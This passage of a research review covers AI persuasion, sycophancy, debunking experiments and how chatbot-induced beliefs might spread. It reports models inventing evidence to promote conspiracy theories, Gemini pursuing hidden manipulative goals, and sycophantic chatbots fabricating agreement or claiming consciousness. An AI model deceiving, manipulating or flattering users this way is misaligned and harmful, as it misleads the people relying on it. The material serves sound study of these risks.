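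The method has also worked on other beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Confidence in those claims fell, especially among the firmest believers, although people near the top of a scale also have the most room to move down. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report a similar effect on much older conspiracy theories. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes new research in which chatbots countered theories that were still emerging. That would be the most useful time to intervene in an outbreak, provided somebody has established the facts by then, which nobody had on the first morning in McMinnville.

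*Just the Facts* (2026) compared eight versions of the chatbot to find out why these conversations work. The only version that did clearly worse than the original was instructed to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. A version that offered relevant facts without trying to persuade anyone lowered belief by 11.6 points. Cutting the chatbot's answers to about half their length made no detectable difference, and neither did warning people that it would try to change their minds. The effect doesn't depend on special respect for machines, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* also found it among people who thought they were talking to a human.

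### Arguing for them

If facts are what persuade people, invented facts might work just as well, because few people can check a claim during a conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a chatbot to either promote or debunk it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

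| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Debunking conspiracy theories was not generally more effective than promoting them, though it produced more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations, as readily as the version without safeguards.

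Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for theories by about two-thirds and left the effect of its debunking almost unchanged. It sometimes began by assembling accurate facts in favour of a theory and ended up arguing against it. But it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is difficult for a fact-checker to flag because each statement is true.

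When the researchers told a fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, to promote a theory, it usually argued against it instead, so belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in these conversations were false, compared with 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can therefore build a capable model that is hard to use for misleading people, though in early 2026 most apparently had not.

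Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After conversations that debunked the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, belief rose by more than 20 points, but the proportion willing to share rose by less than nine, which could be due to chance. There is little other experimental evidence on whether people pass on beliefs they got from a chatbot, and these results suggest that many would keep them to themselves. But nobody actually posted anything, and people too cautious to post about a theory might still mention it to a friend.

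### Agreement and certainty

Those chatbots were instructed to take one side. The evidence is more mixed on the effects of sycophantic chatbots, which take the user's side.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased. The researchers attributed the change in views to a one-sided choice of facts, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. If they are right, removing the flattery but not the selective facts would leave the main cause of the change in place.

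*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which a chatbot instructed to reinforce people's political views did not make them more confident. A chatbot instructed to weaken those views did weaken them, and the effects lasted for up to 21 days.

Sycophancy may matter more in personal disputes, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

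Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one felt about 25% more "in the right" than those who got a more candid one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments where people only imagined being in a dispute. The researchers' explanation, reported in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, is that sycophantic answers are less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

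A warm, human-like style made no difference to these judgements, but it may still affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more if it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

But Cheng and colleagues had no group that thought about the conflict without AI, so the gap between their two groups could come partly from the candid chatbot making people more conciliatory. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who had no chatbot. They gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot.

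The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it pulled people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. With a much more sycophantic chatbot, the moderating effect shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias.

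So using a sycophantic chatbot could be worse than using a candid one but no worse than using none, at least for everyday decisions. Participants also liked the extra-sycophantic version less, which seems to contradict Rathje and Cheng. Perhaps people enjoy agreement up to a point, and current models are already close to it.

These results are less reassuring about delusional spirals. Someone choosing an investment can learn something even from a flattering chatbot, but a user whose chatbot claims to have become conscious gets little useful information along with the praise. Spirals also last for weeks or months, and average results can hide rare harm. The Vanderbilt doctors linked psychosis to chatbot use in about one mental health patient in 7,700. At that rate, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably include no one affected.

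### Manipulation in three countries

Google DeepMind researchers have tested what happens when a chatbot has a hidden goal. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Their nine studies on public policy, finance and health involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

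Some participants read cards that favoured one option, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote an option. In one version, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information. Participants could then act on their opinion, including with money. Because the cards were also one-sided, any extra effect from the chatbot would have to come from the conversation, not just from hearing one side.

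Gemini could change people's beliefs and behavior, but the results differed by subject and country. Most of the other experiments described here tested only Americans or Britons, so their results may not hold in other countries.

Using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make Gemini more successful, which fits the finding that chatbots persuade mainly with facts. Researchers therefore can't measure the harm in a set of chat logs by counting manipulative sentences. They could count flattery and pressure that had little effect and miss a calm list of misleading facts that changed the user's mind.

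### Single conversations and slow drift

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including skilled ones. In text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, each persuader tried to change a participant's mind about a question of British policy. Ordinary people shifted participants' opinions by 4.7 points out of 100, relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters did.

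AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In another of their experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

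These shifts in opinion came from single conversations in which the AI was trying hard to persuade. An occasional hint from a chatbot would presumably have a much smaller effect. Small effects could add up over the years, but only if they last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40% of any shift remained after each month and a chatbot added one point every month, the total (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ...) would never exceed about 1.7 points. Without any fading, it would reach 12 points in a year. The real pattern could lie anywhere between these, since nobody knows whether opinions keep fading at the same rate, and the effects of debunking seem to last longer.

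If opinions keep fading at that rate, occasional hints would move political views very little. A delusional spiral differs because the user returns to the same subject every day and the chatbot agrees. An experiment in which a chatbot spent several weeks agreeing with users about something they cared about would be much closer to the clinical cases than any of these experiments, but it would be hard to get past an ethics committee.

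### Deliberate use by a group or government

A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could instruct it to promote the same belief to hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas sycophancy tends to give different users different beliefs. Most of the models that Costello and colleagues tested would have followed such an instruction.

There is good evidence that such a campaign could be effective. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion. The campaign might not need to hide that it was trying to persuade, since a warning made no detectable difference in *Just the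 Facts*. However, a brief lesson about AI may offer some protection, since it helped people resist persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

Researchers recruit people to talk to the chatbots in these experiments, but an outside group spreading propaganda would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot, and most people ignore political messages. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Conversations that begin with an unwanted message are probably shorter and less trusting than those in a study.

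Opponents could also correct the falsehood. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second, corrective conversation more than reversed the effect of the first, and people were more willing to share corrections than conspiracy theories. If people could freely use both chatbots that promote a theory and chatbots that debunk it, the debunkers might therefore have more influence. A government that controls the main chatbot and the news could block corrections, so it would be the greater danger, although no experiment has tested what people believe after hearing a falsehood from every source for months.

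### Why a change of opinion is not a delusion

None of these experiments produced what a psychiatrist would call a delusion. Some measured support for a policy, which isn't a false belief. In the experiments on false beliefs, most people remained unsure of them. Average belief in a conspiracy theory rose from 55 points to about 69 after GPT-4o without safeguards promoted it.

Their new beliefs were also easy to change, whereas a delusion resists contrary evidence. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% a few minutes later, after GPT-4o explained that the trails were condensation. The participant may partly have been giving the expected answers, but Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this is not a serious problem in online experiments.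 After the correction, people were on average 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. The researchers had to correct the falsehoods straight away, so the experiments can't show whether the beliefs would have hardened if left uncorrected.

Pierre also judges a delusion by how much of the day it takes up and whether the person feels driven to act on it, and a rating from 0 to 100 measures neither. A rating of 69% from the man with Capgras delusion would show how strongly he believes his wife is an impostor, but not that he has to decide each evening whether to let her into the house.

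The debunking results are relevant to the dispute over how to distinguish conspiracy beliefs from delusions. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett argued that conspiracy believers can be as resistant to evidence as people with delusions. Some certainly are, but a few minutes of well-chosen facts weakened the beliefs of many, including people whose belief was deeply entrenched. These results don't show that a chatbot could argue a patient out of psychosis, because the participants were survey volunteers, not psychiatric patients.

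A mass delusion in the sociological sense doesn't require this kind of certainty. If a state's chatbot persuaded ten million people that a minority had probably poisoned the water supply, hardly any of them would be deluded in the psychiatric sense, but the minority would still be in danger.

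## How private beliefs could become shared ones

In the poisoned water example, a government chooses the falsehood. If nobody chooses one, a belief can become shared only if something else leads many separate conversations to it, or if the people who form it in conversation convince others. The earlier cases differ a good deal in both respects.

### The cases compared

| Case | Created or strengthened in one person? | The same one in many people? | Passed on and kept? |
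|---|---|---|---|
| Illness at the mill and the Tennessee school | Yes | Yes | Passed on, but the outbreaks were over within weeks |
| Tic-like behaviour | Probably | Yes in Hanover, less clearly elsewhere | Mostly picked up from videos; often lasted a year or more |
| Ritual abuse allegations | Yes | Yes | Yes, for about a decade |
| AI-associated delusions | Strengthened in some cases; creation uncertain | Similar themes, different details | Little evidence either way |
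| Spiralism | Probably | Partly: shared imagery and a "conscious" persona | Many tried to spread it and few listened; some kept it into 2026 |
| Bixonimania | Not tested | Yes, several chatbots described the same disease | No sign of it |
| Persuasion experiments | Yes, moderately | Only if whoever controls the chatbot picks the belief | Little extra willingness to share; easily corrected |

Only the ritual abuse allegations get a clear yes in every column. Therapists and police officers had learned the same story, looked for it in private conversations and taught it to their colleagues. The chatbot cases are stronger on the first question than on the other two.

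Part of this contrast comes from which episodes people record. An outbreak gets into the medical literature because it spread. If only one worker at another mill had blamed an insect for feeling faint, no sociologist would have asked about her friends. Chatbot cases reach researchers one at a time, through hospitals and news reports, and doctors have little reason to ask whether a patient's friends have adopted the same belief. The real difference between the old and new cases is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

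### A simulated user and a chatbot that agrees

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to ask whether sycophancy could cause a delusional spiral even in a perfectly logical person. Their simulated user is Bayesian, which means that she holds a belief with some probability and changes it by exactly as much as she thinks new evidence justifies. Suppose she wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and that they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

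1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so and a 30% chance that she says they are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, such as the result of a study and a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. The chatbot decides what to tell her. In an impartial round, it picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if it has to.
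4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that a given round is sycophantic. The user starts 50% sure. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it, so most facts are only mildly informative. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

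With these settings, a naive user, who assumes the chatbot is impartial, multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5 after each report in its favour. To become more than 99% sure, she needs 12 more reports for it than against it (1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130, and 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1). An impartial chatbot hardly ever produces such a lead, and by this arithmetic fewer than 1% of users would spiral. With a sycophantic chatbot, one report in favour of the falsehood makes the user 60% sure of it, which makes her more likely to say it in the next round. Once supporting reports lead by five, she is 88% sure, voices the falsehood in almost nine rounds out of ten, and gets support for it whenever the chatbot is being sycophantic.

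Even a sycophancy rate of 10% caused significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot did. At 100%, half of users became convinced of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made up facts at random. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every rate, because its inventions didn't depend on what the user had just said.

Real chatbots are harder to place on this scale. Chandra and colleagues take a rate of 50–70% from SycEval, a test of leading models. But *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same test, models gave up a correct answer to match a user's mistake only about 15% of the time. Under the settings above, a rate of 60% would cause about 36% of naive users to spiral, while a rate of 15% would cause about 5% to do so. A naive user who already holds a false belief will on average keep it if the rate is above about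 17%. Otherwise, the impartial rounds slowly bring her back to the truth.

### Truthful chatbots and suspicious users

Chandra and colleagues then limited the chatbot to true statements, though it could still choose which of its two facts to mention. Only 40% of facts point towards the falsehood, but the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. So a fully sycophantic chatbot that never lies can support a mistaken user in almost two rounds out of three. The restriction made spirals less common but didn't eliminate them.

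They also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is while she works out whether vaccines are safe. She does much better than the naive user:

| | Chatbot can make things up | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | More spirals than with an impartial chatbot at every rate from 10% up | Fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot from 10% up |
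| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; still a clear increase at rates of 10–50%, then a decline from 60% | Fewer than for a naive user, but a clear increase from 20% up |

An informed user stops listening to a chatbot that constantly flatters and lies, but she keeps trusting one that flatters half the time because it also tells her enough that is true. For her, a chatbot that chose only true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because a one-sided choice of facts is harder to detect than a pattern of inventions. Suspicion also failed to protect some real people. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. According to Chandra and colleagues, he began to suspect that the chatbot was being sycophantic but continued to spiral.

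Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. But she lacks some protections that most people have, since she has no friends, newspapers or search engine to consult and never loses interest and ends the conversation. The naive user is also ideal only in her calculations, because she is wrong about what she is talking to. Some experimental evidence does support the basic mechanism. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar Bayesian model and an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help. It concludes that confirming answers can lead people to beliefs far from reality.

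### Why agreement alone drives users apart

The chatbot in this model validates whatever the user says, without promoting any particular belief. In the simulations, the same chatbot made some users almost certain of the truth and others almost certain of the falsehood, depending largely on which opinions they happened to voice early on.

The model has one question with two possible answers, so all of its deluded users share a delusion. Real users choose their own subjects. If 10,000 people spiralled from 1,000 equally popular hunches, each delusion would have ten believers, most of whom would never meet. Sycophancy alone should therefore produce many private delusions rather than a mass one.

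The chat logs fit this fairly well. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots often rephrased and extended something the user had said, then told the user how unique it was and what grand implications it had. Au Yeung and colleagues do list three themes that recur across reported cases: a spiritual awakening or messianic role, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance that the user thinks the AI returns. But a thousand people who each believe that a chatbot loves them don't share a belief, even though they have the same kind of delusion.

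Experiments on ordinary decisions suggest otherwise. The sycophantic chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and in tasks with a correct answer, it also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did, which is reassuring about heavy use. These findings conflict less with the simulation than they seem to, because the simulated users also learn the truth if enough rounds are impartial.

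A rumour could give many users the same starting point. In the model with a sycophancy rate of 60%, if everyone has seen a news story that makes them 60% sure of the falsehood instead of 50%, the share who spiral rises from about 36% to about 55%. The story alone would have left them leaning slightly towards the falsehood, but the chatbot makes over half of them nearly certain of it. Because they all read the same story, they end up with the same false belief. This is the most plausible way for a merely sycophantic chatbot to contribute to a mass delusion, and it might also worsen a gas scare in a school in the same way.

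### When one supporter is not enough

Someone convinced of a strange belief may still fail to convince anyone else. Such a belief may be a complex contagion, which people adopt only after encountering it from several sources. *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) reports the best-known experimental evidence for this kind of spread.

Damon Centola, then at MIT, recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants couldn't contact their buddies, but they received an email whenever a buddy joined a new health forum open only to people in the experiment. In some networks, a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies too. In the others, Centola rewired the links at random, so they led to distant parts of the network. Granovetter's argument about acquaintances suggests that sign-ups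 would spread better in the random networks, because a message travels further if it doesn't keep returning to the same small group.

Centola ran six pairs of networks for three weeks each. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the forum spread more than four times as fast. People who received a second email were significantly more likely to join than those who received only one. A third email had a smaller effect, and Centola detected no effect from further ones, though few people received that many.

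People who had heard from more buddies also stayed more involved. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one email ever came back to the forum, compared with over 30% after two and about 40% after three. This suggests that support from several people helps a behaviour to last as well as to spread. But members wrote much of the forum's content, so people who joined late, after several emails, would have found more to read. That could also explain why they returned.

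Joining a forum is easy, and Centola expected social support to matter more for harder behaviours. "Getting a colonoscopy is hard," he told MIT News. "Just hearing about it is probably not going to convince you to do it." Telling your family that a computer program has chosen you for a mission is also hard. If Centola's reasoning applies to beliefs as well as health behaviour, a lone believer should usually fail to convince anyone, as most spiralists failed to.

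### If a chatbot counted as a supporter

An affirming chatbot might change this. Suppose a woman has ten contacts, 1% of people hold some strange belief, and the believers are scattered at random. She will adopt the belief if at least two of her contacts hold it. The chance of that is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − (10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.4%.

Now suppose that she hears about the belief from one contact and asks a chatbot, which agrees with it. If the chatbot stands in for the second believer, she needs only one believing contact, and the chance is

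1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

That is about 22 times as high. The difference depends heavily on how common the belief already is:

| Share of people who believe | Two believing contacts needed | One believing contact and a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0045% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 26% | 65% |

A chatbot would therefore matter most while a belief is still rare, which is when it would otherwise be most likely to die out.

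The calculation rests on the untested assumption that a chatbot's agreement can replace a person's. It also exaggerates the effect in some ways. Believers are usually friends with one another, so a woman who knows one may well know two. A chatbot might also argue against the belief, which would make her less likely to adopt it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against a conspiracy theory even when researchers had told it to promote it.

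Research on conformity also gives reasons for doubt. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people take what others say as evidence, from normative influence, in which they go along with a group to be accepted. According to *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), it is unclear whether either kind carries over to AI, which lacks many of the qualities that give human groups their influence. Earlier research summarised in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to humans in simple perceptual tasks, but that informational conformity to robots gets stronger when the answer is very uncertain, as in judging emotions.

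That pattern would make a chatbot a reasonable substitute for a second believer in one respect: it could make a claim about consciousness or mould seem better supported. But it can't sit next to the believer at dinner while her relatives laugh at her. For beliefs that people are embarrassed to hold, a human ally may matter much more than a chatbot.

AI can also enter a social network more directly, as an agent that posts, votes or chooses on someone's behalf. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, gave language models the same choices about energy policies and messaging apps that several hundred people had made. Each option came with the share of the person's peers who already supported or used it. The models generally supported or adopted an option at a lower share than people did. In simulations where GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI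 model, made the decisions for 20% of a network, energy policies got 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and 2.22 times as many members switched to a new app.

Feng and colleagues assumed that people would give an AI's choice as much weight as a friend's, which is also the assumption in the calculation above. The policies and apps they tested were also sensible ones. A model that readily adopts a new messaging app when its peers do might not adopt their belief that the moon is hollow.

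### Seeds and followers

A belief can reach many people even if believers rarely convince anyone, provided that chatbots keep producing new believers. Suppose chatbots separately convince some number of people, the seeds, and each believer goes on to convince R others on average. The seeds convince R times their own number, those people convince R times theirs, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is

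seeds × (1 + R + R² + …) = seeds ÷ (1 − R).

With 10,000 seeds, the total is about 11,000 if R is 0.1, 20,000 if R is 0.5 and 100,000 if R is 0.9. The share of believers who got the belief directly from a chatbot falls from nine in ten when R is 0.1 to one in ten when R is 0.9, and the rest got it from other people. If R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, and the belief can keep spreading without new seeds until there is no one left to convince.

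Spiralism probably had a low R, because few people responded to its posts. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) estimates that online "spiral" networks had thousands of participants, which is broadly in line with Lopez's estimate of 10,000 cases. If R was 0.1, chatbots would have had to produce about 9,000 of those 10,000 cases directly, which is conceivable for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

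If R, the average number of people each believer convinces, is well below 1, removing the source is an effective way to stop the spread. Once a company withdraws or repairs the model, the existing believers convince a few more people, who convince fewer still. If R is just below 1, the spread takes much longer to stop. The belief could stop spreading even if the people who already hold it never change their minds.

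R is unlikely to be constant, however. If people need two believing contacts to adopt the belief, the chance of adoption rises much faster than the number of believers. In the example with ten contacts, doubling the share of believers from 1% to 2% nearly quadruples the chance of adoption, from 0.4% to 1.6%. Enough seeds in one close community could therefore push R above 1 there, even if the belief would die out anywhere else. A few hundred believers in one town are much more likely to do this than ten thousand scattered across the world.

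Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, describe what they believe is the first model in which each person is influenced by both a chatbot and other people. They simulated networks of 1,000 people who tended to conform to their neighbours. The networks settled on a false belief and kept it unless a small number of well-connected "teachers" learned the truth and held to it. But the model's standard settings push everyone towards the same falsehood, and an undecided person would move towards it even without neighbours. The model can help explain how a network gets stuck in a false belief, but it assumes that users are drawn to the same belief, which sycophancy alone doesn't cause.

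### Many people, few models

Relying on a handful of models could produce that agreement. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, and any adviser has a 5% chance of giving a particular wrong answer. If they ask 1,000 independent advisers, about 50 people will hear the wrong answer, and there is practically no chance that most of them will. If they all ask one model that gives everybody the same answer, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that nobody hears the wrong answer and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

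Real models fall in between, because they don't always give the same answer twice. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors that copies of a model made on 50 forecasting questions, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. By a standard formula, ten such copies are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

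Checking a model's answer with another company's model may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the 0.77 comes from measuring error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. By that measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. But all three models tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen, so they did share some mistakes.

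Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' mistakes, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected if people were simply learning the truth. Spiro calls the shared bias "built but not yet activated". The test was weak, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured and looked for a change within a few months of the launch. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain or the afterlife may have more reason to adopt its answers.

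*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims that different models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests with no single right answer. It reports that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, nearly all the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test with 15 newer models and disputes this description. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but a weaver appeared in only 13.6%, fewer than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer images appeared, including a glacier and a candle. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Neither group of researchers asked people for metaphors, so we don't know how much more original human answers would have been, and people were comparing time to a river long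 before AI.

Spiralism roughly fit the pattern of one dominant answer and many rare ones. Most personas wrote about spirals and recursion, while some went their own way or even opposed it. But a model compares time to a river when the user leaves the choice of metaphor to the model, and a user who asks for a comparison to a goat will get one. People who share a model should therefore converge most on subjects where they have no view of their own, and least on the private hunches that start many delusional spirals.

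Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) give an everyday example of the first kind in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*. A newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly and gradually comes to identify with a social group they would never have chosen. This doesn't require flattery, because the newcomer had no existing opinion for the chatbot to endorse. If thousands of newcomers asked the same model, many of them could come to identify with the same group without ever meeting.

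Guingrich and colleagues argue, on theoretical grounds, that because most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, an update to one of these could shift many people's beliefs in a single direction. The effect would depend on the update. One that makes a model more agreeable, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, strengthens whatever each user already thinks, so it would produce more delusions at the same time, but their content would differ from user to user. An update that changes a model's answers, for instance on whether it is conscious, could give millions of people the same new idea. GPT-4o may have had both effects to some degree, since it was sycophantic and also tended to bring up spirals.

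### The dials of belief

In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and colleagues offer a way to think about such changes. Like Pollak and colleagues, they treat a chatbot's output as testimony, and they describe settings such as its memory and manner as dials that change how much weight a person gives that testimony. They compare this to pharmacology: brain chemicals such as dopamine seem to affect how strongly a person responds to new evidence, and a chatbot's settings might have a similar effect from outside the brain.

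The model of Chandra and colleagues suggests how much such a setting could matter. In it, each reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, so an undecided user becomes 99% sure after a lead of 12 replies. If a warmer manner or a better memory raised the multiplier to 2, a lead of seven would be enough. If a cooler manner lowered it to 1.1, it would take 49. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how far a real setting changes the weight people give to a chatbot's answers.

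Morrin and colleagues argue that the same settings could support people's wellbeing in a clinic or influence what a whole population believes, and they worry about who controls those settings.

However, more convincing chatbots would lead people to the same belief only if somebody also supplied the content. Morrin and colleagues mention three cases where somebody does: extremist recruitment, political clones of real people, and products that aim to produce spiritual experiences. Pollak (2026) imagines a "one-to-many microcult", in which an influencer releases a chatbot that plays the influencer, and each follower scans a code and talks to it alone. Followers would get the same doctrine, adapted to their own doubts. Unlike a guru in an ashram, whose hours are limited, the chatbot could talk to each of them all night.

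Pollak acknowledges that this is speculation, though Grant's Architect is a partial example. A private guru may also be worse than a public one at holding a movement together. Members of a congregation see one another worship, which gives each of them the several supporters that Centola's experiment suggests people need, while someone who follows a private guru alone has only the guru's word that other followers exist.

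### What isolates users

Long conversations with a chatbot can leave less time for other people, and perhaps less patience with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that supported users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and found the effect its title describes. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that people in the reported cases redirect their interest in company towards the AI more than they lose it, although they acknowledge that this is partly their own interpretation.

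Isolation makes a private delusion worse but less likely to be shared. Someone who stops seeing friends has fewer people to talk them out of a belief. They also have fewer people to convince, which lowers R, and fewer who could provide the second or third voice that a strange belief needs to spread. Pollak compares a user and a chatbot to the two atoms of a molecule, bound more strongly to each other than to anything else. But he doesn't think society will break up completely into such pairs, because he expects people to adapt.

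Isolated people can still find one another online, as the spiralists did, but they mainly meet people who already believe. This contact could help them keep a belief without adding many new believers, which is roughly what happened with spiralism.

Pollak imagines a situation in the home that comes closest to combining a common source with close contact. Families already share smart speakers, and he expects them to share an AI that plans meals, settles arguments and tells bedtime stories. If the AI began to support one parent's suspicion of the neighbours, the rest of the household would hear the suspicion from both the parent and the AI, and perhaps soon from one another. A friend who tried to reason with them would face a whole family instead of one person, though the family would probably find it much harder to convince people outside the household.

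## Safeguards that past episodes suggest

Doctors, employers and the police have dealt with psychogenic outbreaks and false accusations for centuries, but have seldom been able to test which measures worked. A health officer who reassures a frightened school has no identical school to leave alone for comparison. Of these measures, restrained news reporting has the best data on its effects, which come from suicides on an underground railway.

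### A quick investigation and a credible answer

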